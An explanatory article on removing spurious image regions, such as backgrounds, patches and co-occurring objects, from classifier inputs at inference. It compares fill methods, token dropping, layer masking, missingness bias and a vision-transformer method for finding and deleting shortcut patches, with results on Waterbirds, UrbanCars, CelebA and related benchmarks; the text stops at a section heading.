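# Masking spurious image regions at inference, with and without retraining

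## What is masking at inference, and which failures is it meant to fix?

Masking at inference is a way of correcting an image classifier after training. Software removes part of each new image, usually the background or an object beside the subject, before the classifier assigns a label. For example, a classifier that has learned to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds labels a gull in front of a bamboo forest as a landbird. Nearly all the waterbirds in its training set had water behind them and nearly all the landbirds had trees, so the background was an easy way to predict the right label. Removing the forest is meant to make the classifier label the image from the gull alone.

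Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such pictures on purpose by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set of the resulting benchmark, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

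### Spurious features, groups and the worst group

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as spurious if it predicts the label but isn't causally related to it. Spurious features are also commonly called shortcuts. Core features belong to what the label names, such as a waterbird's plumage or webbed feet. A cue is one visible instance of a feature, such as the stretch of sea in a particular image.

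Images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature form a group. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The table below combines group sizes from Izmailov and colleagues with test accuracies from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). The accuracies are for an ordinarily trained network, averaged over five runs.

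| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 96.5% |
| All test images | | | 91.2% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 72.9%, so the network labels more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land as landbirds. Cue-aligned accuracy is accuracy on images whose background agrees with the label (the first and fourth rows). The network rarely errs on these images.

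Average accuracy hides the failure, especially when it is computed the usual way. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so that the average describes performance on data like the training data. For the figures above, this weighting raises the average from 91.2% to about 98%, because waterbirds on land then make up only about 1% of the weight. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the failure either. Their standard network classified every training image correctly, in every group, but reached only 60.0% on the worst group at test time.

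The 60.0% figure and the 72.9% in the table come from the same benchmark and the same 50-layer network, ResNet-50, for which Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8%. Baselines also differ between architectures. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) reports 89.3% for a mid-sized vision transformer with extensive pretraining and 71.7% for a very small one. A claim that some remedy "reaches 90%" on Waterbirds is therefore hard to judge without knowing the same model's score before the remedy.

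### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image yields a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network converts each patch's pixels into a vector, called a token, and adds a position embedding, a second vector that encodes the patch's location in the image. It also puts a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence. The class token collects information from the other tokens, and in the design that Ghosal and Li describe, its final state represents the whole image. A linear layer then turns that state into a score for each label.

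Between input and output the tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each of which has a self-attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step transforms every token separately. Self-attention mixes them. From each token $i$ the network computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values,

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

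where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The better token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the more of $j$'s content flows into $i$. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel. After a single block, the token at the gull's wing can already contain information about the forest, and so can the class token.

A transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing because attention sums over whatever tokens are present. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to delete the tokens of suspect patches. It deletes them after the network has added the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens keep their original places. This is token dropping, and it puts nothing in the patch's place. Pixel masking instead overwrites the region with a flat colour, noise or invented scenery.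 The network processes this filler like any other image content, so the filler can itself cause errors.

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has no tokens to drop. It slides small filters across the image, and each layer produces a feature map, a grid of vectors in which each vector depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. Information therefore spreads across the image layer by layer, though in the deep layers a single location depends on much of the image. The network then averages the final feature map over all locations and applies a linear layer. Because the filters need a complete rectangular grid, masked regions must be filled with some values.

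Convolutional networks and transformers also differ in which features correspond to an image region once processing has begun. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), a study of how a cue's influence travels through a network, matches a region to feature-map locations in a convolutional network and to image tokens in a transformer. The transformer's class token has no location, so a regional mask never covers it. This is one reason to distinguish early masking, which removes a region before the network processes the image, from late masking, which removes the features at the region's location after the network has processed the whole image. By then, the region's content may also be present in other features.

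### Four combinations of training and testing

Masking can be applied during training, at test time, both or neither. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from comparing two of these four setups.

| | Tested on full images | Tested on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on full images** | Ordinary baseline | Masking without retraining |
| **Trained on masked images** | Test of whether the weights still respond to the shortcut | Masking with retraining |

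Moving along the top row changes the input but not the weights, so any gain comes from removing the region. A loss is harder to interpret. The deleted region may have held something useful, or the network may handle masked images badly because its training included none. Moving down the right-hand column shows what retraining adds once the region is gone. The lower-left cell helps locate the problem, though nobody would train on masked images in order to deploy on full ones. A network trained on the benchmark without its backgrounds could not have learned from it to link water with waterbirds. If the network still fails on waterbirds on land, the cause must be something else, such as an association from earlier pretraining or unfamiliarity with busy backgrounds.

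Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a version of this design on Waterbirds. They trained networks on ordinary composites and on birds against uniform grey, and tested each network on both. For networks trained and tested on full images, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the training backgrounds were balanced, 73.8% when 95% of them matched the label and 38.4% when all of them did. The baseline accuracy and the room for improvement therefore depend heavily on how many counterexamples the training set contains.

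### What "without retraining" covers

Masking without retraining leaves the classifier's weights unchanged after ordinary training. For most of the models in question, that meant pretraining on a large general collection such as ImageNet, then training on the benchmark itself. Masking may still require data and preparation, because something must find the region to remove in each image. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, use held-out images to identify suspect patches, then a small separate classifier to flag similar patches in new images.

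Retraining can update all of a classifier or only its last layer. Izmailov and colleagues write a classifier as $m = h \circ e$, where the feature extractor $e$ turns an image into a vector and the head $h$, usually one linear layer, turns that vector into label scores. Last-layer retraining keeps $e$ fixed and fits a new $h$, while full fine-tuning updates both. The mid-sized transformer that Ghosal and Li tested has 86.1 million parameters, but a two-label linear head on its 768-number class token has only 1,538. A new head can change how much each existing feature counts towards a label but not what the features encode, so if one feature responds to both bird and water, any weight the head gives that feature applies to both.

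The term "last-layer retraining" also doesn't specify which images the new head is trained on. Kuhn and colleagues retrain it without group labels, on images from which they have already deleted the suspect patches. The better-known procedure of Kirichenko and colleagues uses full images, with equal numbers from each group.

### The benchmarks, and whether the shortcut has a region of its own

Masking requires a shortcut whose pixels can be deleted without deleting the object. Many real shortcuts meet this condition. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) lists the watermark on horse photographs in one widely used dataset and the marks that particular hospitals or devices leave on chest X-rays. In the skin-lesion collection that Le and colleagues studied, 8,349 of 17,881 benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside the lesion, and no malignant image does. A medical classifier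 may instead exploit the patient's position, the type of scanner or the size of the image, in which case there is no region to cut out. *Localized Shortcut Removal* also counts the pasture around a cow as a global shortcut. But a pasture is easy to mask, however much of the picture it fills, because it does not overlap the cow.

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. In Waterbirds, the background can be fully separated from the bird because the images are composites and every bird comes with an exact outline.

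UrbanCars has two separable shortcuts, the background scene and a second object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) placed a car in the centre of an urban or rural scene, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to its right. The task is to tell urban body types (sedans, hatchbacks) from country ones (trucks, vans). Scene and object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25%. The combinations of label, scene and object form eight groups. UrbanCars is a much harsher test than Waterbirds. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scores 98.5% on average, with groups weighted as in training, and 20.0% on its worst group.

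ImageNet-9 contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, along with versions whose backgrounds come from other images. Li and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the drop in accuracy when backgrounds come from a random class instead of the same class. The background is again a separable region. But Zawish and Davy (2026) point out in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* that random swapping doesn't create the stable pairing of class and background found in Waterbirds.

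*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts an existing collection of real photographs by what else each picture shows, such as cats with sinks or dogs with surfboards, which produces 12,868 sets across 410 classes. In the cat-versus-dog task on the MetaShift documentation site, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, and the opposite pairings form the minority groups. The shortcut is only partly separable. It is mostly in the area around the animal, but it is not confined to one kind of region, and Zawish and Davy count 11 scene contexts in the version they use.

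CelebA has no such region. The task is to decide whether a celebrity is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 images show blond men. The evidence of gender is in the same face and hair as the evidence of hair color, so a mask that removed one would damage the other.

### The methods usually compared

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training images and uses no information about groups. GroupDRO (Sagawa and colleagues) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{g}[\ell]$, and needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation, because when a network fits every training image perfectly, no group has a higher loss than the others for GroupDRO to reduce. On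 Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% under standard settings and 84.6% with a much heavier penalty on large weights.

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training. It trains one ERM model, then trains a second model with more weight on the training images the first got wrong. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, refits only the last layer of an ERM model on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. Its premise is that ordinary training already produces good core features and the last layer just weights them badly.

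All of these comparisons use some group information. Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods that infer the groups during training are tuned on a validation set in which minority groups are well represented.

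## What does the model see once a region has been removed?

Two methods can remove the same pixels and still reach very different accuracies because the network receives something different in their place. In one Waterbirds experiment, worst-group accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 71.6% depending only on what surrounded the cut-out bird. A score for "masking the background" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the fill.

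### Filling the hole

The simplest fill is a flat colour, usually black or the dataset's average colour. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this choice arbitrary because a network with additive bias terms responds to zeros too, even though pixel values near zero seem neutral. The colour can also count as evidence for a class. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse when part of the image was filled with black.

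Filling the region with noise avoids a uniform colour, but ordinary pixel noise looks nothing like a photograph. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses 1/f noise, which is closer because its coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones, as in natural scenes. The paper places each cut-out object on black, on white and on 1/f noise, so one can check whether a result depends on the filler. Blurring disturbs the network less, but it hardly removes the region. It preserves broad areas of colour, such as the blue of the sea, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the label of images they had blurred completely.

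Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content, which gives the most natural picture. However, plausibility depends on the same correlations that masking is meant to break. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) avoids learned inpainting because a model completing a flower may add an insect to it. On Waterbirds, a model filling in the scene around a duck might well add a pond.

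A substituted background comes from another real photograph. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to compare such substitutions, and their ResNet-50 results show how much each one lowers accuracy. The larger training set in the table has about four times as many images as the smaller one.

| Background at test time | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.3% |
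| From another image of the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| From an image of a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |

The second row is a useful control because its backgrounds still suit the label. Accuracy still falls by 12 points with the smaller training set, so rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting probably account for part of every loss in the rows below. Accuracy is higher with a black background than with a random scene, which often suggests a wrong class. But it is unclear how much of the 23-point gap between black backgrounds and the original images is a reaction to the black area itself.

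### Leaving nothing in the patch's place

In a vision transformer the software can delete the tokens of the unwanted patches, as Kuhn and colleagues do with suspected shortcuts. An attention mask has the same effect without shortening the sequence. It adds a number $b_j$ to every score that token $j$ receives:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} + b_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d} + b_m)}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } j \text{ stays} \\ -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ goes.} \end{cases}$$

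Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a removed token gets no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. Suppose a token attends to three patches with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first patch leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which the softmax rescales to 0.6 and 0.4.

A blackened first patch, by contrast, still supplies a key and a value. If its new key matches the query less well and its exponential term halves, the three weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so a third of the output comes from the black square's value.

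Replacing a token with a vector of zeros inside the network doesn't delete it either. A key of zeros has a score of 0, and $\exp(0) = 1$, so the token keeps a share of the attention. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tested zeroing on registers, extra tokens with no place in the image that the model uses for global computation. Zeroing them in the DINOv3 model cut classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points. The zeros also caused a divergence tens to hundreds of times greater than plausible replacement vectors did, so much of the model's apparent dependence on the registers' content was a reaction to the zeros.

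An attention mask matches true deletion only if it applies in every block. Then no remaining token attends to a removed one, and the class token's final state is the same as if the removed tokens had been deleted. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) implements removal this way, using a large negative number in place of minus infinity. Jain and colleagues combine deletion with masking. They drop tokens, then pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask those, so that images with different numbers of missing patches can be processed in one batch. In transformers that average their patch tokens at the end instead of using a class token, the average must also leave out the removed patches.

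Researchers disagree about how unusual a shortened sequence is for a network trained on complete ones. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) delete one token at a time, record the change in the model's confidence, and argue that the input stays within the model's natural input space. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values* treats partial images as unlike the training data and offers fine-tuning with random masking as a remedy. The amount removed probably explains much of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues remove one token of 196, whereas a background mask may remove 150. The rescaling then greatly increases the weight of the remaining tokens.

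Tokens are also coarse. A bird's edge crosses many 16-pixel patches, and each patch must be kept or removed whole. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch was due for removal. Applied to a background, their rule would delete every patch along the bird's outline, perhaps including the bill and legs. Keeping every patch that contains part of the bird would instead leave a rim of background around it.

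### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues coined the term missingness bias for changes in a prediction caused by how a region was blanked out rather than by the loss of its content. Their main experiment compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar size, a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, with 22 million. On 10,000 validation images, they removed 16-pixel squares in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They blacked out the squares for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

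When half of the squares were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones. The transformer labeled a flatworm with pieces missing as a flatworm or sea slug. The ResNet's labels also changed quickly when the least salient squares were removed first, so lost content can't be the main explanation.

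Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel helped little. Retraining helped the ResNet much more. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing from every training image, the ResNet kept its predictions far better, while the transformer behaved much as before. The transformer's result is the best evidence that dropping tokens does little harm to a network trained without missing patches.

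This comparison changes the architecture and the removal method together. In an additional test, the same transformer received black squares too. It still suffered much less than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage belongs to the transformer and part to the deletion. (Zawish and Davy set zeroed pixels against dropped tokens in CLIP.)

Another of their tests is closer to removing a shortcut. They removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO photographs and checked whether the classifier still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Some change would be reasonable, though, since a person in the picture makes a tennis racket more likely.

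These results are from 2022, on networks trained with only random crops and flips. Many later training recipes erase or grey out parts of the training images, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained that way loses far less accuracy under grey masks. Newer results also suggest that a supervised transformer can still classify images well with much of the background masked. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) masked the ViT-B/16 input patches whose features correlated most strongly with the class token, and most of these patches were background. ImageNet accuracy held up with more than half of the patches masked, and at best rose by 1.2 points. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) keeps only about 10% of the patch tokens in each trial. It keeps them in square blocks because scattered tokens generally changed the prediction too little to be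 informative.

Medical images give a less comfortable picture. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that finds a brain tumour in a full scan but answers "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant tissue and leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked images, $p_{\text{masked}}$, and on clean ones, $p_{\text{clean}}$:

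$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}) = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c) \log \frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

In one of the three image collections, black squares scored 0.170, the average colour 0.097 and an attention mask 0.150. The attention mask, which had worked so well on ImageNet, barely helped here. For scale, a two-class model whose predictions shift from 50:50 to about 78:22 scores 0.17 with natural logarithms.

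Part of that score may reflect hidden tumours rather than bias. The masks are random and cover up to 15/16 of the image, so they often hide the tumour, and "healthy" is then a sensible answer. But the skew persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where tumours are most likely, so hidden tumours don't explain all of it.

The remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear map to its output scores, $R(z) = Wz + b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked image agrees with the original prediction on the clean one. This lowered the score from 0.170 to 0.009. On the brain scans, retraining the whole network on masked images did better still. The success of such a small correction suggests that much of the bias is a general tilt towards certain labels, and that the network still extracts usable features from the visible part.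 MCal has a flaw as a method for removing shortcuts, because its target is the prediction on the full image, which includes the shortcut. A version for shortcut removal would need true labels.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

A convolutional network can't drop tokens, but Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking lets it run on an irregular part of an image. The method carries a mask through the network alongside the features. Before each convolution, it sets the masked region to zero, then fills a thin strip along the border with averages of the neighbouring visible values. Without this strip, the sudden change from image to zeros would activate edge-detecting filters.

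After the convolution, a location counts as visible if any of its inputs was visible. The rule preserves information at the border, which would otherwise shrink with every layer. At the end, the network averages its feature map over the visible locations only. For a feature map $x$ and a mask $m$ with ones at visible locations, this is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(x \odot m)}{\operatorname{mean}(m)},$$

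where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The division stops the features from fading merely because less of the image is visible. None of this requires retraining.

A ResNet-50 with layer masking kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of each image was missing in random 16-pixel squares. The next table gives accuracy averaged over all masked fractions, from 0% to 100% of the image. The irregular segments follow colour and texture boundaries.

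| What is removed, and in which order | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel squares, random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| 16-pixel squares, least salient first | 58.2% | 62.1% | 70.3% |
| Irregular segments, random | 39.5% | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| Irregular segments, least salient first | 76.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |

The top row is the setting that made missingness bias well known, and it is close to a worst case because scattered black squares look like a crossword. Removing a background is much more like the bottom row, where the gap between black fill and layer masking is 4 points instead of 40. However, a method that deletes suspicious patches one by one can leave a scattered pattern, and on a convolutional network it would then need layer masking.

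Vision transformers remained more robust than the ResNet, even when the ResNet used layer masking. Layer masking has finer resolution, though, because its mask follows individual pixels instead of 16-pixel squares.

### SegDebias: a background that favours no label

None of the fills described so far depends on how the classifier responds to it. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) instead computes a new background for each image and adjusts it until it gives the classifier no evidence for either label.

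Their classifier is CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space. It can classify images without training on the task by comparing an image's vector with those of prompts such as "A photo of a waterbird" and "A photo of a landbird", then choosing the label of the closest prompt. Because nobody trained this classifier on the skewed Waterbirds set, any link it makes between water and waterbirds comes from pretraining. Wu and Cai first checked that the link exists. Across 1,500 images, the prompt closest to the background alone tended to be the one closest to the full image.

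The method first locates the object. The detector Grounding DINO takes the text "Photo of a bird" and draws a box around the bird, and the segmentation model SAM traces the bird inside the box. The user has to name the kind of object the labels describe but doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

Next comes the optimisation. Let $x_b$ be the image with the bird cut out, $f$ CLIP's image encoder and $t_i$ the vector of prompt $i$. SegDebias looks for a small change $\delta$, confined to the background, that makes the background equally similar to every prompt:

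$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i<j} \big[\cos(f(x_b+\delta),\, t_i) - \cos(f(x_b+\delta),\, t_j)\big]^2.$$

Wu and Cai's printed formula adds $\delta$ to the image's vector, but their next step adds it to the pixels, which, unlike the vector, can be confined to the background. The search stops once no two similarities differ by more than 0.001 and takes less than 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre GPU. The software then pastes the original bird into the adjusted background, and CLIP classifies the result.

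Equal similarity without the bird doesn't guarantee that the background will be neutral once the bird is put back, because attention mixes bird and background and their effects don't simply add up. The optimisation also runs on an image with a bird-shaped hole, so part of $\delta$ may offset the hole instead of the scenery. The method therefore needs testing, and Wu and Cai compared it with simpler fills on Waterbirds using CLIP's large ViT-L/14 model.

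| Input to CLIP | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited image | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird only, background masked | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Bird on Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Full SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Masking the background accounts for 11 of the 26 points that the full method gains. Filling the background with Gaussian noise hurts accuracy more than the misleading scenery did. The bird's pixels are the same as in the bird-only version, so the 29-point difference in average accuracy between the two must come from the noise's effect on CLIP.

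The fourth row is harder to interpret. Wu and Cai describe its background in almost the same words as the noise in the third row, yet the two differ by 30 points on the worst group. Some detail of how they generated or blended the noise must matter a great deal, but their description doesn't show which one. The value of the optimisation is therefore uncertain, since it adds 7 points over random repainting but 38 over plain noise.

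Among methods that don't change CLIP's weights, the best competitor in the SegDebias comparison reached 68.8% on the worst group, while the best method with training reached 86.9%. On CelebA, where SegDebias keeps the hair and neutralises the rest of the picture, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6%. That is a sizeable gain, given that hair also carries evidence of gender.

Smaller versions of CLIP fared worse on Waterbirds. With ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, but average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.8%. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, and the average fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so something still pushes ViT-B/16 towards the wrong label on the worst group after the edit. The test set balances the backgrounds, so removing them took away no information about the label, unless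 Wu and Cai weighted the average by each group's share of the training data. The average more likely fell because of the altered background itself and errors in the cut-out.

### What the outline of a mask reveals

Even a perfectly neutral fill leaves the outline of the removed region visible. Someone who sees a photograph of a face with a black, sunglasses-shaped area across it can tell that the person was wearing sunglasses, and a classifier can use the same clue.

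In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much a mask can reveal about an image's class. Attribution methods score each pixel's importance to a prediction. A common test of such a method deletes the pixels it ranks highest, retrains the classifier and checks how far accuracy falls. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

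Their analysis splits up the information about the label $C$ in a masked image $x'$. With $M$ for the mask and $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the visible pixels' contribution, and the second is the mask's. The third cancels the mask's contribution only if the mask is hard to recover from the picture. With a flat fill, the mask is trivial to recover, so the third term is zero. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the mask always covers the object. The visible pixels then contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit, so a retrained classifier can score 100% on images with the object removed.

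Rong and colleagues fill in the removed region to hide the mask. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. With this fill, rankings of attribution methods were nearly the same with and without retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.15. The fill didn't fully solve the problem, though. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that just smoothing the attribution maps, which changes the geometry of the masks, still lowered mean accuracy in most comparisons that used this fill.

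These masks came from a classifier that had processed the full image, so they could encode its prediction. Xiao and colleagues tested plain object outlines by replacing the object in ImageNet-9 photographs with either a black silhouette or a black rectangle the size of its bounding box. A ResNet-50 trained on the larger set of ordinary photographs classified 55.8% of the silhouette images and 34.0% of the rectangle images correctly. Networks trained on the edited images reached 70.9% with silhouettes and 54.3% with rectangles, compared with 11% for guessing. Silhouettes preserve the object's shape, but they also leave more of the background visible than rectangles do.

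Even a rectangular mask reveals the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it could not learn from backgrounds, yet it still correctly classified 23.6% of the images in which a rectangle covered the object.

Balasubramanian and Feizi controlled for the amount of visible background in another way. They masked the object, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The scrambled mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's shape. If the network got no information from the original mask's shape, accuracy should be much higher with the scrambled mask, which exposes parts of the object. Accuracy rose most on average with layer masking, so its predictions depended least on the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black and grey fill. Training with grey patches made the network more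 robust to grey fill, but for sunglasses it still seemed to use the outline.

How much the mask's outline matters for shortcut removal depends on whether it traces the object being classified or the shortcut. Removing the background around a bird leaves the bird's own outline, and its shape is a core feature. But removing a hydrant beside a car leaves a hydrant-shaped hole, which a classifier can use in place of the hydrant. Similarly, if the coloured patch beside a mole is replaced by a round black hole, the hole would predict "benign" as reliably as the patch did. A classifier retrained on images with such holes has ample opportunity to learn this, whereas one that never saw them in training has had little.

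Dropping tokens doesn't fully hide the mask's shape from the model. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it makes a transformer insensitive to both the fill colour and the shape of the mask. There is no fill, so its colour can't matter, but the claim about shape is less secure. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the missing positions can still be recovered from the input, and retraining could teach a network to use them.

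## Can a vision transformer find and delete its own shortcut patches?

Unlike the masks described so far, Kuhn and colleagues' method does not need someone to supply an outline or the name of the object to keep. It searches a trained vision transformer's internal vectors for patches that look like a shortcut, then drops the tokens of similar patches from every new image. On three small benchmarks, this raised accuracy for the group that the shortcut misleads by 9, 43 and 6 percentage points, without changing the weights. Refitting the last layer on the masked images then raised it much further on two of the benchmarks but barely raised it on the third.

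### Finding distinctive patches

The method starts with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the benchmark. The search then uses a held-out validation set with class labels but no record of which images contain the shortcut.

Each image first becomes a single vector, the average of its patch tokens after the last block $L$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_L^t(x),$$

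where $h_L^t(x)$ is the final state of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of patch tokens, without the class token. Principal component analysis reduces the vectors to 50 dimensions, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits them into two clusters. One cluster should collect the images that contain the shortcut.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) independently supports this expectation. It plots the last-layer vectors of a ViT-B/16 trained on skin lesions. The images grouped mainly by whether they showed a coloured patch, and among those without one, benign and malignant lesions were mixed together. The split isn't always clean, though. The *Supplementary Material* (2025) to the Kuhn paper gives clustering accuracies of 100% for knee X-rays, 91.6% for watermarked photographs and 76.0% for skin lesions. On the skin lesions,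 using three clusters instead of two lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.0% to 56.7%.

The next step looks for patches that are typical of one cluster and rare in the other. The software takes the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre and reads off every patch's key vectors in the last attention block. Averaging a patch's keys over the 12 attention heads gives $K(p)$, and the patch's mean distance to the patches of the other cluster is

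$$D(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert_2 .$$

A patch of bandage should lie far from every patch in the cluster without bandages. Plain skin occurs in both clusters, so it should have close neighbours in the other one. A prototypicality score $P(p)$ ranks the patches. The preprint gives no formula for $P$, but a figure caption indicates that it combines distances to the other cluster with distances within the patch's own cluster. The 200 highest-scoring patches per cluster serve as prototypes, about ten for each of the 20 images.

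### Deciding which cluster holds the shortcut

A patch can be distinctive without being spurious. In a cluster of mostly benign moles, for example, the features that make a mole look benign could also be distinctive. Kuhn and colleagues therefore score each cluster on how well it matches the expected effects of a shortcut.

A shortcut occurs mostly with one label, so its cluster should be homogeneous:

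$$h_c = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K = c)}{H(C)},$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the class label over all images and $H(C \mid K = c)$ is the uncertainty that remains inside cluster $c$. The skin validation set has about 200 images per class, and roughly 100 of the benign images but only one of the malignant ones show a bandage. A perfect split would give the bandage cluster a homogeneity of 0.92 and the other cluster 0.08.

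The score also uses the classifier's confidence, measured by the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 0 or 1:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A classifier that relies on bandages will be confidently right about benign lesions with a bandage and confidently wrong about malignant ones. In the bandage cluster, the Brier score should thus be near 0 for the dominant class ($B_{\text{dom}}$) and high for the other class ($B_{\text{other}}$). The method picks the cluster with the highest average of three terms:

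$$\frac{1}{3}\Big[h_c + \exp(-B_{\text{dom}}) + \big(1 - \exp(-B_{\text{other}})\big)\Big].$$

Only the last term separates a misleading feature from a useful one, since a cluster of unmistakably benign moles would also be homogeneous and easy to classify. With the skin data, that term would depend on about one validation image if the clusters were perfect. Relying on so few images seems to have done no harm here, because a manual check found that the method identified the right shortcut every time. But the term would be an unreliable basis for choosing a cluster on a dataset with no counterexamples.

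### Descriptions in words

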